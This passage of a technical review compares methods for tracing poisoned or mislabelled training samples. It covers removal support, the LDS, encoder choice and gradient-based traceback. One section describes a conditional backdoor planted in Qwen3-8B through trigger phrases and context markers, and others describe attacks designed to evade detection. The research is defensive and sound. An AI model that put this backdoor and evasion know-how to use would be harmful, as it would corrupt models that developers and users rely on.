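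The support of a query is the smallest number of training samples whose removal makes the model misclassify the query. Finding this number exactly would require training on every possible subset, which is infeasible, so experimenters delete samples in the order the trace ranks them. Singla and colleagues first delete the 1,280 top-ranked images from CIFAR-10 and retrain. If the model still classifies the query correctly, they record the support as larger than 1,280. Otherwise they try 640, then 320 if the query is still misclassified or 960 if it isn't, and keep narrowing the range this way. This search gives an upper limit on the real support, and a method that reaches a lower limit for the same query has found more influential samples.

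This measurement takes a lot of compute. Singla and colleagues allow seven steps per query and train five models at each, so one query takes 35 retrainings and 100 queries take 3,500. A rival method needs its own retrainings because it ranks the samples differently. On ImageNet they had only enough compute for one model per step and 30 queries, which makes 210 retrainings. With a single model, random variation between training runs can be mistaken for an effect of the deletion.

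The size of the support also depends on the query. If the model was only barely right, almost any deletion may change its answer, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing methods on the same queries. When a trace searches only one class, a fair comparison should also include a random choice of samples from that class, because deleting many samples from a class makes it a less likely answer whichever ones they are. For example, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 aeroplanes, and deleting any 1,280 of them makes "aeroplane" a less likely answer.

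### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on one particular deletion. Their linear datamodeling score, or LDS, checks whether a method can predict what happens when the developer trains on random parts of the data. The method gives each training sample i a score τᵢ for the query. The experimenters draw random subsets S₁ to Sₘ, often half the training set each, and add up the scores of the samples in each one:

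g(Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ, over all samples i in Sⱼ

They then train a model on each subset and record its output f(Sⱼ) for the query, such as the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. The score is

LDS = ρ(f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ); g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ))

averaged over many queries. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks.

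If four training samples A, B, C and D have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the subsets AB, AC, BD and CD have predicted values of 8, 6, 3 and 1. If the models retrained on these subsets give the correct class leads of 2.1, 2.4, 0.5 and −0.3, only AB and AC are in the wrong order. The sum of the squared rank differences, Σd², is then 2, and the LDS is 0.8.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough. Because the subsets are random, the same models can be used for every query and every method, so the LDS needs much less compute than removal support for large comparisons. Training noise raises the compute again, since a common remedy is to train five models on each subset and average them.

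Even that leaves a bias, according to Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. With R models per subset,

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and a good approximation for the rank version. On CIFAR-10 the typical λ was 3.43. At that level a flawless method would score about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. On a text task with a λ of 0.19, it would score 0.98 with five. An LDS of 0.4 on pictures can therefore be a better result than an LDS of 0.4 on text.

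Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from how much models trained on the same subset disagree, and correct for it. Using two models per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets then gave the accuracy that had previously required 96.

A more basic limitation is that the LDS adds up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two models of the data can give individual samples the same scores but predict different effects when the samples are combined, and the LDS can't distinguish them. This is a problem for poisoning, where an attack often needs a minimum number of poisons to work. Suppose an attacker plants 50 poisons and any 10 are enough. A random half of the training set will contain about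 25 of them and almost never fewer than 10, so the attack succeeds on practically every subset. The output then hardly varies with the number of poisons, so finding all 50 would barely raise a trace's LDS.

Nearest-neighbour traces have another disadvantage on the LDS: they produce only a list of candidate samples, and the LDS requires a positive or negative score for every sample. Singla and colleagues therefore score each sample by the inverse of its distance from the query, positive if their labels match and negative if they don't, and set all but the top 5% to zero. They consider removal support the better guide for debugging because it tests changes aimed at one specific prediction.

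### The choice of behaviour

Counterfactual measures also depend on which number represents the model's behaviour. In a September 2026 study of a clothing classifier by Li and colleagues, the exact rankings by loss and by raw class score agreed on the order of only about 70% of pairs of training samples, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The choice can also change which method scores higher. Li and colleagues gave 20% of CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels and used gradient-based methods to rank the pictures by how much they harmed predictions on a trusted set. The methods included TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training, and LiSSA, which approximates influence functions. When they defined harm by the loss, LiSSA had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.535, compared with 0.349 for TracIn. When they used the raw score of the correct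 class, TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.602, compared with 0.421 for LiSSA.

Their most revealing experiment planted a conditional backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, of which 500 were poisons. Each poison contained a context marker ("Review Set"), a trigger phrase about a "calibration protocol" and a wrong answer. Another 500 questions contained the same kind of trigger with a different context marker ("Practice Set") and the correct answer. These samples are harmless, so a good trace should not select them. After training, the model gave the attacker's answer to 81% of test questions that had both the trigger and the "Review Set" marker, and remained about 94% accurate on the controls.

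Li and colleagues then looked at the 500 samples that each method ranked highest. For feature similarity, averaged over three training runs, 49% of these were poisons, 21% were harmless samples with the trigger and 30% had no trigger. Since there were also 500 harmless samples with the trigger in total, the method's false positive rate on them was 21% too, twice the 10% that a random selection would give. The method had partly found the trigger phrase instead of the combination that caused the wrong answers. The false positive rate over all innocent samples doesn't reveal this problem, because it was under 6%.

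TracIn did far better, but only with the right definition of the behaviour.

| Method and behaviour | AUPRC | False positive rate on harmless samples with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.105 | 10.2% |
| Feature similarity | 0.492 | 21.2% |
| TracIn, loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11.8% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 2.9% |
| TracIn, raw score of the answer | 0.872 | 0.1% |

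The poisons had wrong answers but unaltered explanations, so it makes sense that the loss on the explanation was useless. A researcher who used the loss on the whole response, a common default, would have concluded from the AUPRC that TracIn was no better than similarity.

Retraining largely confirmed the ranking. Deleting the 500 samples that TracIn selected by the answer's score cut the attack success rate from 81% to 5%. Deleting all 500 poisons had about the same effect, although TracIn had missed roughly 80 of them. Deleting the samples selected by similarity left the rate at 57% on average, with very large differences between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, where the backdoor was weaker, similarity did better than TracIn with the answer's score, with an AUPRC of 0.63 compared with 0.46.

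Li and colleagues also changed the query they gave each method. When they replaced the attacker's answer with the correct one, TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.87 to 0.06, while similarity's stayed the same because similarity doesn't depend on the answer. When they removed the trigger from the query, similarity's AUPRC fell to 0.075, below random selection.

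## Which feature space should the distances be measured in?

In the dog-to-cat attack on CIFAR-10, changing the encoder improves the same neighbour test from barely better than guessing to almost perfect. The choice of encoder can therefore determine whether a nearest-neighbour search works.

An investigator can choose among four feature spaces. The suspect model's own features require no additional encoder. An encoder trained without labels, such as the public image network DINOv2, can't have been affected by wrong labels in the training set. Singla and colleagues used this kind of encoder for ordinary predictions. A developer could also train an encoder specifically for attribution, so that distance approximates measured influence, though researchers have tried this mainly on image generators. Finally, the investigator can compare gradients, the directions in which each sample pushes the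 model's parameters, much as Shan and colleagues do in their traceback system.

### How a wrong label moves a picture

Suppose a picture of a dog carries the label "cat". With cross-entropy, the loss on that picture falls fastest if its feature vector moves in the direction

w_cat − Σ p_c w_c, over all classes c

where w_c is the last layer's weight vector for class c and p_c is the probability the model gives that class. If the model starts out giving 90% to "dog" and 10% to "cat", this works out as 0.9 (w_cat − w_dog). Training can't move the feature vector directly. It changes the parameters of the earlier layers instead, but the effect is similar, and the picture drifts towards the cats and away from the dogs. By the time the model gives "cat" 99%, the factor has shrunk from 0.9 to about 0.01. The picture then hardly moves any more, but it now sits among the cats.

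*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) describes the end point of this process, known as neural collapse. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class tend to contract to a single point, and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible. This happens even when all the labels are random. A network normally gives similar features to pictures that look alike, but when some of those pictures carry a different label, it has to learn to place them far from the others. In a fully collapsed feature space, a dog labelled "cat" would have only samples labelled "cat" around it, so Deep k-NN would keep it.

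*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) shows part of this movement for a backdoor on CIFAR-10 that poisons 1% of the data. The poisoned pictures are indistinguishable from clean pictures of their true class in the raw pixels, but in the trained network's penultimate layer they gather towards the average of the class the attacker assigned to them.

The movement takes time. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image network on CIFAR-10 with various kinds of wrong labels and saved it at several points during training. At each point, they counted the pictures whose ten nearest neighbours in the network's own feature space mostly had a different label.

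| Source of the wrong labels | Labels truly wrong | Flagged after 2 epochs | Flagged after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, combined votes | 8.3% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| Human annotators, one per picture | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| Human annotators, worst label | 39.4% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Random changes | 20.3% | 22.3% | 8.8% |

After two epochs, the vote gave a fair estimate of how many labels were wrong. After 40 epochs, it missed most of the wrong labels, because the network had learned to predict nearly all of them. The nearest class other than the labelled one was the picture's true class for at most 8% of the wrong labels, and on CIFAR-10 this happened less often than it would by chance.

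The penultimate layer, the usual choice for a nearest-neighbour search, is risky when the labels themselves are in doubt. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) attached a nearest-neighbour classifier to successive layers of a network and recorded the layer at which its prediction settled on the network's final prediction. Predictions settled in the early layers for typical pictures, but only in the last layers for mislabelled or confusing ones. A dog mislabelled as a cat may therefore still be among dogs halfway through the network but among cats in the penultimate layer.

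### One neighbour test, several feature spaces

The experiments so far don't rule out a simpler explanation, that features learned from labels are bad at exposing wrong labels. In October 2026, Dey and Islam tested this by changing only the features. They used the FLIP attack, which changed 1,500 labels (3% of CIFAR-10), and scored each picture by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label.

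They applied this neighbour test in three feature spaces: the penultimate layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels, DINOv2, and another ResNet-32 trained in the same way on the correct labels. The last served only as a control, because a defender who had the correct labels would not need to search for the poisoned ones.

On the dog-to-cat attack, the AUROC was 0.546 with the poisoned model's features, 0.967 with DINOv2's and 0.995 with the clean-label control's. Features learned from labels therefore work very well for this task if the labels are correct. The poisoned model's features fail because it learned them from the same labels that are being checked.

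Dey and Islam also tried a prototype test. It averages the feature vectors of all samples with the same label, leaving out the fifth of them that lie furthest from a first average. A sample's score is

max over c of (φ · μ_c) − φ · μ_y

where φ is the sample's feature vector, μ_c is the average for label c and μ_y is the average for the label the sample carries. The score is zero if no other class fits better than the sample's own label. The table gives the AUPRC, for which a random ranking would score 0.03.

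| Feature space | Neighbour test, truck to deer | Neighbour test, dog to cat | Prototype test, truck to deer | Prototype test, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A good feature space seems to be necessary, but once there is one, the choice of test also matters a great deal. Dey and Islam conclude that the feature space decides the outcome, not the test. This is right for the poisoned model, where no test did well, but too strong for DINOv2, where replacing the neighbour test with the prototype test doubled the AUPRC on dog-to-cat.

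The advice to use an independent encoder reverses for some methods. Activation clustering, an older defence, ignores how well a label fits. It splits the samples of each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. Among the samples labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned model's features but 0.122 with DINOv2's, far worse than guessing. Dey and Islam explain that the poisoned model has learned the trigger, so its features separate the poisoned samples from the rest of the class, whereas DINOv2 has not learned it. Their argument for an independent encoder applies only to tests that compare a sample with its label.

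### Results at a threshold a defender could set

Dey and Islam tested what an AUROC of 0.967 means in practice. They flagged every picture for which more than half of the 20 nearest neighbours in DINOv2's feature space had a different label, a rule that a defender can apply without knowing how many poisons there are. They then deleted the flagged pictures and retrained the model.

| | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
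|---|---|---|
| Pictures flagged | 2,981 | 2,728 |
| Recall | 91.3% | 67.7% |
| Poisons among the flagged pictures | about 1,370 | about 1,016 |
| Precision | 46% | 37% |
| Attack success rate before deletion | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Attack success rate after retraining | 8.6% | 53.6% |

In both attacks, more than half of the flagged pictures were clean. This may be acceptable for cleaning a dataset, since the defender loses only 3–4% of the clean pictures, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied the picture.

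A different rule, which sets the threshold from the shape of the score distribution, raised recall on dog-to-cat to 95.7%. But it flagged 5,917 pictures, so precision fell to 24%. Dey and Islam did not retrain a model on the remaining pictures.

Dogs and cats are harder because DINOv2 places some of them together. Dey and Islam counted how many training pictures of one class would pass the neighbour test if they were labelled as another. The count was 265 for dogs labelled "cat" and zero for trucks labelled "deer". The count rises further when several mislabelled pictures lie close together, because each then counts as a neighbour with a matching label for the others. Distances from an encoder trained without the labels can't reveal a wrong label on a picture that the encoder would also have placed in the wrong class.

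### Better detection, less safety

When the prototype test chose the same number of pictures to delete, the attack success rate after retraining was much lower, at 0.2% on truck-to-deer and 24.3% on dog-to-cat, averaged over three training runs. On dog-to-cat, however, the prototype test's AUROC was 0.951, lower than the neighbour test's 0.967, so a defender who chose by AUROC would have picked the neighbour test and ended up with about twice the attack success rate.

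Confident learning, a standard method for finding wrong labels, has the same problem. It uses a classifier's predicted probabilities for samples that the classifier was not trained on. With DINOv2 features it reached an AUROC of 0.959 on dog-to-cat, again higher than the prototype test, but left an attack success rate of 67.3%. Selecting by AUPRC would have avoided both choices, since the prototype test scored about twice as high as either.

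Dey and Islam report cases where AUPRC is misleading too, but these are less convincing. A finer-grained version of the neighbour test raised the AUPRC on dog-to-cat from 0.348 to 0.424, yet the attack success rate also rose, from 53.6% to 56.9%. That difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs. In another comparison, increasing k from 200 to 500 lowered the attack success rate from 0.7% to 0.3%, although the AUPRC had already peaked. But the larger k also flagged more pictures for deletion, so the two models were trained on different amounts of data.

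Catching more poisoned samples didn't always reduce attack success either. In one experiment, the attacker knew the prototype test and chose which labels to change in order to evade it. The defender used either the prototype test or the neighbour test to select 5% of the data for deletion. The prototype test caught 28.4% of the changed labels and the neighbour test caught 45.0%, but the attack success rates after retraining were 24.2% and 22.2%, too close to tell apart over three runs. Dey and Islam describe this as saturation, meaning that past some point, further deletion stops reducing attack success. They haven't located that point, and it isn't known whether it is the same for other attacks. They suggest correcting the suspicious labels or giving those samples less weight instead of deleting them, but they tested neither.

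Using a separate encoder also took little time. Putting all 50,000 pictures through the small DINOv2 took 278 seconds on their hardware, about 8% of the time needed to train the model once, so the whole procedure, including the final retraining, takes about 1.08 training runs. Searching the poisoned model's own features takes about two, because that model has to be trained first.

These results come from one small dataset, one network architecture and essentially one trigger, a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. A nearest-neighbour classifier on its features gets 96.3% of the pictures right without any training on the dataset. Medical scans or satellite images might not form such neat groups in its feature space. The poisoned pictures were also unaltered, so the results don't carry over to poisons that imitate another picture's features or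 contain a visible trigger.

The experiment was also an audit, so it did not start from a query. It measured whether a feature space exposes wrong labels. Dey and Islam did not test whether the space also connects a particular error to the samples that caused it. A traceback that searched the "cat" samples for the neighbours of a misclassified dog might well find the mislabelled dogs first in DINOv2's feature space, since they look like dogs. But it would rank mislabelled dogs that had not contributed to the error just as high.

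### When the model's own features are good enough

An investigator with access to an early copy of the model can avoid much of the distortion. In experiments by Li, Fan and colleagues on the worst human labels, even the plain loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.980 after two epochs, compared with 0.757 after 40. Developers often save early copies during training, but a buyer who receives only the finished model won't have them.

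On text, a model's own features have worked better than those of a general-purpose model. In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) changed some of the training labels on web-search snippets in eight subject areas and on film reviews labelled positive or negative, then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on these texts. To detect the changed labels, they counted how many of each training text's nearest neighbours among 1,000 validation texts shared its label. With 10% of the labels changed at random, detection accuracy on the snippets was 89.2% using BERT's features and 61.9% using those of Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model not trained on the task. On the reviews, the figures were 73.2% and 29.5%.

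This looks like the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result, probably because the set-ups differ. Dang and colleagues kept the version of BERT that did best on the validation set, which may have limited how many wrong labels it memorised. They also took the neighbours from texts that BERT hadn't trained on, so training could not have shifted those texts' features to fit their labels. And Llama's features did not separate the classes well, whereas DINOv2's do for CIFAR-10. When the wrong labels made up 20% of the data and were concentrated in one dense group of snippets, as a poisoner might arrange, BERT's advantage disappeared (79.5% against 79.8%).

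The encoder must therefore separate the classes in question without having memorised the wrong labels. A general-purpose encoder has never memorised those labels, but it may not separate the classes. The suspect model usually does separate them, but after long training it has memorised the wrong labels too.

### Gradients instead of features

In 2020, Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimum tests for any measure that selects training samples to explain a prediction. The randomisation test compares the measure's rankings under the trained model and an untrained one. If the two are nearly the same, the measure fails because it ignores what the model learned. The same-class test checks whether the top-ranked sample belongs to the class the model predicted. For the subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, so that cats and lorries might share a label,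 and trained a model on those. The top-ranked sample for a cat should still be a cat.

They ran the tests on six datasets of pictures, text and tables. The percentages are averages.

| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 62% | 64% |
| Euclidean distance, penultimate layer | Passed | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine similarity, penultimate layer | Passed | 89% | 64% |
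| Cosine similarity, all layers | Failed | 87% | 74% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

Cosine similarity of gradients performed best. It ignores the gradients' length, so a few samples with very large gradients can't dominate the results, as they did with influence functions and the dot product. Most of its success on the same-class test comes from comparing residuals (the predicted minus the correct probabilities). Residuals alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the similarity of the inputs also contributes.

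In the subclass column, the penultimate layer was no better than the raw input at finding the right subclass, while using all the layers together helped. This also fits how features change during training, since training a network to give cats and lorries the same label does little to keep them apart in its last layers.

The tests are minimal requirements, though. None of them involves removing a sample and retraining the model. A trace that searches only the predicted class passes the same-class test automatically, whatever measure it uses. A trace with DINOv2 would fail the randomisation test, because its ranking within a class is the same for every model. This independence from the model would be a serious defect in explaining why a particular model gave its answer, but it makes DINOv2 useful for checking whether somebody changed a label.

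Once a model has memorised wrong labels, the size of the gradient no longer distinguishes mislabelled samples from correctly labelled ones. The gradient for a layer combines the layer's input with an error signal passed back from the output, and this signal is close to zero when the model has learned to predict the wrong label. Li, Fan and colleagues found that the pattern of the gradient still holds information. They take the absolute value of every entry, divide by the total, and compare the result with the average for each class. A dog labelled "cat" has the layer inputs of a dog and the error pattern of a cat, so it matches neither class well. They flag the picture if the match improves when they recompute the gradient with the label "dog".

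On the worst human labels, after 40 epochs, this method gave an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.758 for the vote of the ten nearest neighbours in the model's own feature space. Across 22 combinations of network and image data, the averages were 0.949 and 0.733. On text, the lead was similar but the scores were much lower, at 0.723 and 0.534. Li, Fan and colleagues did not compare the method with a separate encoder such as DINOv2, so it isn't clear which an investigator should prefer.

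The details of the comparison matter a lot. When Li, Fan and colleagues kept the signs of the entries, which makes the method close to the cosine similarity that did best in the 2020 tests, the AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.765. Dang and colleagues also had mixed results with cosine similarity of gradients. They removed the 20% of snippets it ranked as most suspicious and retrained BERT. Test accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.2% when the wrong labels were concentrated in one group, but fell from 88.6% to 73.8% when they were random.

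## How accurately can poisoned samples be traced?

In some experiments, nearest-neighbour methods have found almost every poisoned sample. In others they have found only about half, or have flagged several clean samples for each poisoned one. Much of this variation comes from the type of attack, and some from how the researchers set up the test.

In the best-known success, Peri and colleagues reported in 2019 that Deep k-NN, which discards samples whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, detected over 99% of two kinds of clean-label poison on CIFAR-10. For the feature collision attack, they made 16 sets of 50 poisons, and the rule removed 799 of the 800 with k = 5,000. In the convex polytope attack, the poisons surround the target in feature space instead of all moving towards the same point. The researchers hid five of these poisons among 500 pictures used to fine-tune a network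 in each of 102 trials, and the rule removed all 510 with k = 50. None of the attacks worked on the retrained models.

The 99% is recall, the share of poisons that were removed. Precision, the share of removed pictures that were poisons, was much lower. In the feature collision test, Deep k-NN removed 0.6% of the clean pictures. If each set of 50 poisons was mixed into the full 50,000 training pictures, that is about 300 clean pictures for every 50 poisons, or 14% precision. In the convex polytope test, it removed 4.3% of the clean pictures, about 21 for every five poisons, or 19% precision.

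The set-up also suited the method. The network had learned its features from clean pictures before the poisons were added, so the poisons couldn't distort those features. Both attacks produce the pattern the rule detects, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may do worse where this pattern is missing. Some of the attacks were fragile, too. Deleting a random 10% of the pictures stopped a third of the convex polytope attacks, although it removed only 47 of the 510 poisons.

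### The same rule on later attacks

Shan and colleagues adapted Deep k-NN for traceback and tested it on two later clean-label attacks. Bullseye Polytope arranges the poisons at a fixed distance around the target in feature space. Witches' Brew creates poisons that change the model's parameters much as training on the mislabelled target would. The table compares the results with those of the researchers' own traceback system. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

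| Attack and dataset | Poison in the data | Deep k-NN | System of Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 36.1% / 74.3% | 98.4% / 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 0.01% | 57.9% / 79.6% | 99.3% / 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 49.3% / 53.9% | 99.7% / 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1% | 53.5% / 47.2% | 99.1% / 97.9% |

Deep k-NN traces poisons far better than random guessing, although Shan and colleagues describe its performance as similar. A random selection has a precision equal to the share of poison in the data, so guessing would give a precision near 50% only if half the data were poisoned. The actual share is 0.01% for Bullseye Polytope and 1% for Witches' Brew. In the first row, there are about five poisons among 50,000 pictures, and the reported figures imply that Deep k-NN flagged about ten pictures and caught three or four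 of the five. Ten pictures chosen at random would include a poison about once in a thousand tries. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN flagged roughly 550 pictures, of which about 270 were poisons, where chance would have given five or six.

The rule helped locate the poisoned samples, but around half of its flags were wrong, which is too many for a traceback.

The large difference from the 2019 results is harder to explain. Recall fell but precision rose, which could mean that the rule flagged fewer pictures. Shan and colleagues don't report the k they used, so we can't separate the effect of the newer attacks from the effect of k. They also seem to have run Deep k-NN as an audit after the attack, without starting from the misclassified picture, so their figures don't measure how well a search around that picture would have worked.

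### Why a poison can be far from its target

On both datasets, Deep k-NN's recall was at least 20 percentage points lower for Witches' Brew than for Bullseye Polytope. This is expected, because of the two attacks, only Bullseye Polytope requires its poisons to lie close to the target.

Training on a picture labelled "frog" moves the last layer's weights for "frog" in the direction of that picture's feature vector. Suppose the target, an aeroplane, has the features (1, 1). The attacker wants the "frog" weights to move in the direction (1, 1), because that raises the aeroplane's frog score fastest. A single poison at (1, 1) would do this. Two poisons at (2, 0) and (0, 2) would also do it if the model fits both equally well, because their updates would then add up to the direction (1, 1).

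Each of those two poisons is 1.41 away from the target, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. An ordinary frog picture at (1.3, 0.6) is only 0.5 away, with a cosine of 0.94. A nearest-neighbour trace would rank the ordinary frog above both poisons by either measure. The real attack is less constrained than this example, because it can work through the parameters of many layers and spread its effect over hundreds of pictures.

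### Searching for a group of samples

Shan and colleagues' system starts with the whole training set and repeatedly discards groups of samples that the misclassification doesn't depend on, until only the suspected poisoned samples remain. It doesn't rank samples by their distance from the query.

It begins by mapping each training sample x to the gradient

∇ ℓ(F(x), NULL)

Here F(x) is the model's output, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and NULL is an artificial label that gives every class the same probability. The gradient covers only the last layer's parameters and estimates how they would change if the model forgot the sample. With ten classes, the part of the gradient for class c is (p_c − 0.1) φ(x), where p_c is the model's probability for c and φ(x) is the sample's feature vector. If the model is 99% sure that a picture shows a frog, the map multiplies the picture's feature vector by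 0.89 in the "frog" part and by about −0.1 in each of the others. The map doesn't use the sample's own label. For ImageNet, the researchers kept a random 1% of these numbers to save time.

When the last layer is linear, the probabilities depend only on the penultimate features φ(x), so the map adds no information to them. But it does move apart samples that the model treats differently. Shan and colleagues report that, for one attack, it separated poisoned samples from clean ones that were inseparable in the ordinary features.

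Next, the system splits the mapped samples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the samples lie as close as possible to one or the other. It then tests whether the attack needs a given cluster D₁. Retraining without D₁ would be the direct way to find out, but the system saves time by fine-tuning the existing model to minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), NULL) over D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over all other samples

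where y is a sample's label. This makes the model uncertain about the samples in D₁ while it keeps its answers on the rest. Shan and colleagues call this unlearning.

The system then gives the altered model the original query and measures its loss on the attacker's label. If the loss has stayed the same or fallen, the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, so the attack didn't depend on cluster D₁, and the system discards it. In a CIFAR-10 backdoor attack, the average loss before unlearning was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. The loss fell to 0.02 (98%) when the system unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 (0.1%) when it unlearned a poisoned one.

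The system splits the remaining samples again and repeats the test until it can't discard any more. This took three or four rounds for backdoors and about eleven for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, where the poisons lay between clean clusters.

A short proof supports the replay test. Let α be the share of clean data in the full training set, and α′ the share after removing a cluster. Let B and P be the original model's average losses on clean and poisoned data, and B′ and P′ the losses of a model trained without the cluster. With ideal training, the original model minimises αB + (1 − α)P, and the other model minimises the same sum with α′ in place of α. Neither can beat the other at its own task, so

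αB + (1 − α)P ≤ αB′ + (1 − α)P′

α′B′ + (1 − α′)P′ ≤ α′B + (1 − α′)P

Multiplying the first line by α′ and the second by α, and then adding them, cancels the clean losses and leaves

(α − α′)(P − P′) ≥ 0

If removing the cluster lowers the loss on poisoned data, then P − P′ is positive and α′ can't be larger than α. The remaining data is therefore no cleaner than before, so the cluster contained no more than its share of the poison, though it may still have contained some. The test works well only if the clustering has already separated clean and poisoned samples almost completely. Shan and colleagues write that the clusters they discarded were always purely clean, but a recall below 100% implies that they also discarded a few poisoned samples.

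### Results of the group search

Shan and colleagues tested the system on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassifications for each. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every case. For the Bullseye Polytope attack on ImageNet, only about 128 of the 1.28 million pictures were poisoned, and a typical trace found 125 of them and wrongly flagged about one clean picture. For a simple backdoor on ImageNet, with 10% of the data poisoned, precision and recall were both 99.1%.

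The ImageNet traces took 2.5 to 3.5 hours on one GPU. Influence functions hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs of the same make. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, influence functions had precision and recall below 69% for the same simple backdoor.

Older backdoor defences did well only on easy attacks. One of them, which looks for unusual directions in the feature vectors, reached 96.0% precision and 93.7% recall on the simple ImageNet backdoor. Its precision and recall were 43.2% and 67.4% on a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, and 2.1% and 15.1% on a backdoor in a malware detector.

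The group search can also report that nobody poisoned the data, which a trace with a fixed k cannot do. An ordinary error tends to depend on many parts of the training set, so unlearning either of the first two clusters should affect the error. If the system can't discard a cluster in the first round, it stops and reports no poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary errors from each of their five datasets, and on errors they had caused by manipulating the input instead of the training data. The system reported no poisoning for any of them.

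Attackers who know how a tracing method works can make it less accurate, but precision and recall stayed above 90% when Shan and colleagues attacked their own system this way.

### The poisons that the search missed

The system missed up to 3.2% of the poisons, and Shan and colleagues suspected that these had contributed little to the attack. They tested this on the backdoor with the glasses, where recall was 97.1%. Removing the missed poisons and repeating the attack lowered its success rate by 0.08% on average, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen poisons. This supports their explanation, but the comparison rests on an average of about two missed poisons per trace, because the dataset has only 762 training pictures.

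For clean-label attacks, there is indirect evidence that the system misses mainly the poisons that didn't work. When the researchers let the attacker alter the poisons more strongly, the success rate of Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 rose from 29.2% to 97.6%, and recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%. The researchers didn't test the idea directly by removing the missed poisons and retraining.

If the explanation is right, recall understates how well the system finds the samples that changed the model's behaviour. But a poisoned sample that had no effect can be just as useful for identifying its supplier as one that did.

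### A search that starts from the misclassified picture

*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method much closer to the basic nearest-neighbour trace. It looks only at training pictures with the wrong label that the model gave the query, and takes the k nearest to the query. It splits these into two clusters with k-means and flags one as poisoned, which avoids flagging all k neighbours regardless of how many are poisoned. The method takes little compute because it needs only feature vectors.

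The reported precision is 99% and the reported recall is 95% for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, with k = 25. No other attack or dataset was tested. There are several reasons not to rely on these results, although they look like a large improvement over Deep k-NN.

The paper gives two opposite rules for choosing the poisoned cluster. The introduction and one equation select the cluster whose centre is nearer to the query, which makes sense for an attack that places poisons around the target. The section on thresholds and the printed algorithm select the farther one. Following the printed algorithm would therefore flag the wrong cluster whenever the poisons are in the nearer one.

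The scores are also inconsistent. A precision of 99% and a recall of 95% imply an F1 of 97%, but the abstract gives 96% and the list of contributions gives 95%. Rounding could explain the 96% but not the 95%. The paper reports recall of at least 99% for k between 20 and 25, which contradicts the 95% at k = 25.

A larger problem is that the reported recall is too high for the stated amount of poison. Abomakhleb and colleagues write that they poisoned 10% or 20% of the training data, at least a thousand times the share that Shan and colleagues used for the same attack. On CIFAR-10, 10% is 5,000 pictures. A method that chooses from the 25 nearest neighbours can flag at most 25 of those, so its recall couldn't exceed 0.5%. The reported recall must have been calculated on a smaller set of poisons, or with a version of the method that clusters the whole class, as the printed algorithm does. Accuracy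 also fell to 36.7% after the attack, which is strange because Bullseye Polytope is meant to change the answer for only one picture, and the poisoned model of Shan and colleagues was still 93% accurate on clean pictures.

Tracing poisons through nearest neighbours may well work, since the nearest neighbours of a Bullseye Polytope target should include its poisons. But we can't tell from the published figures how accurate the method is.

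### A backdoor that plain similarity can trace

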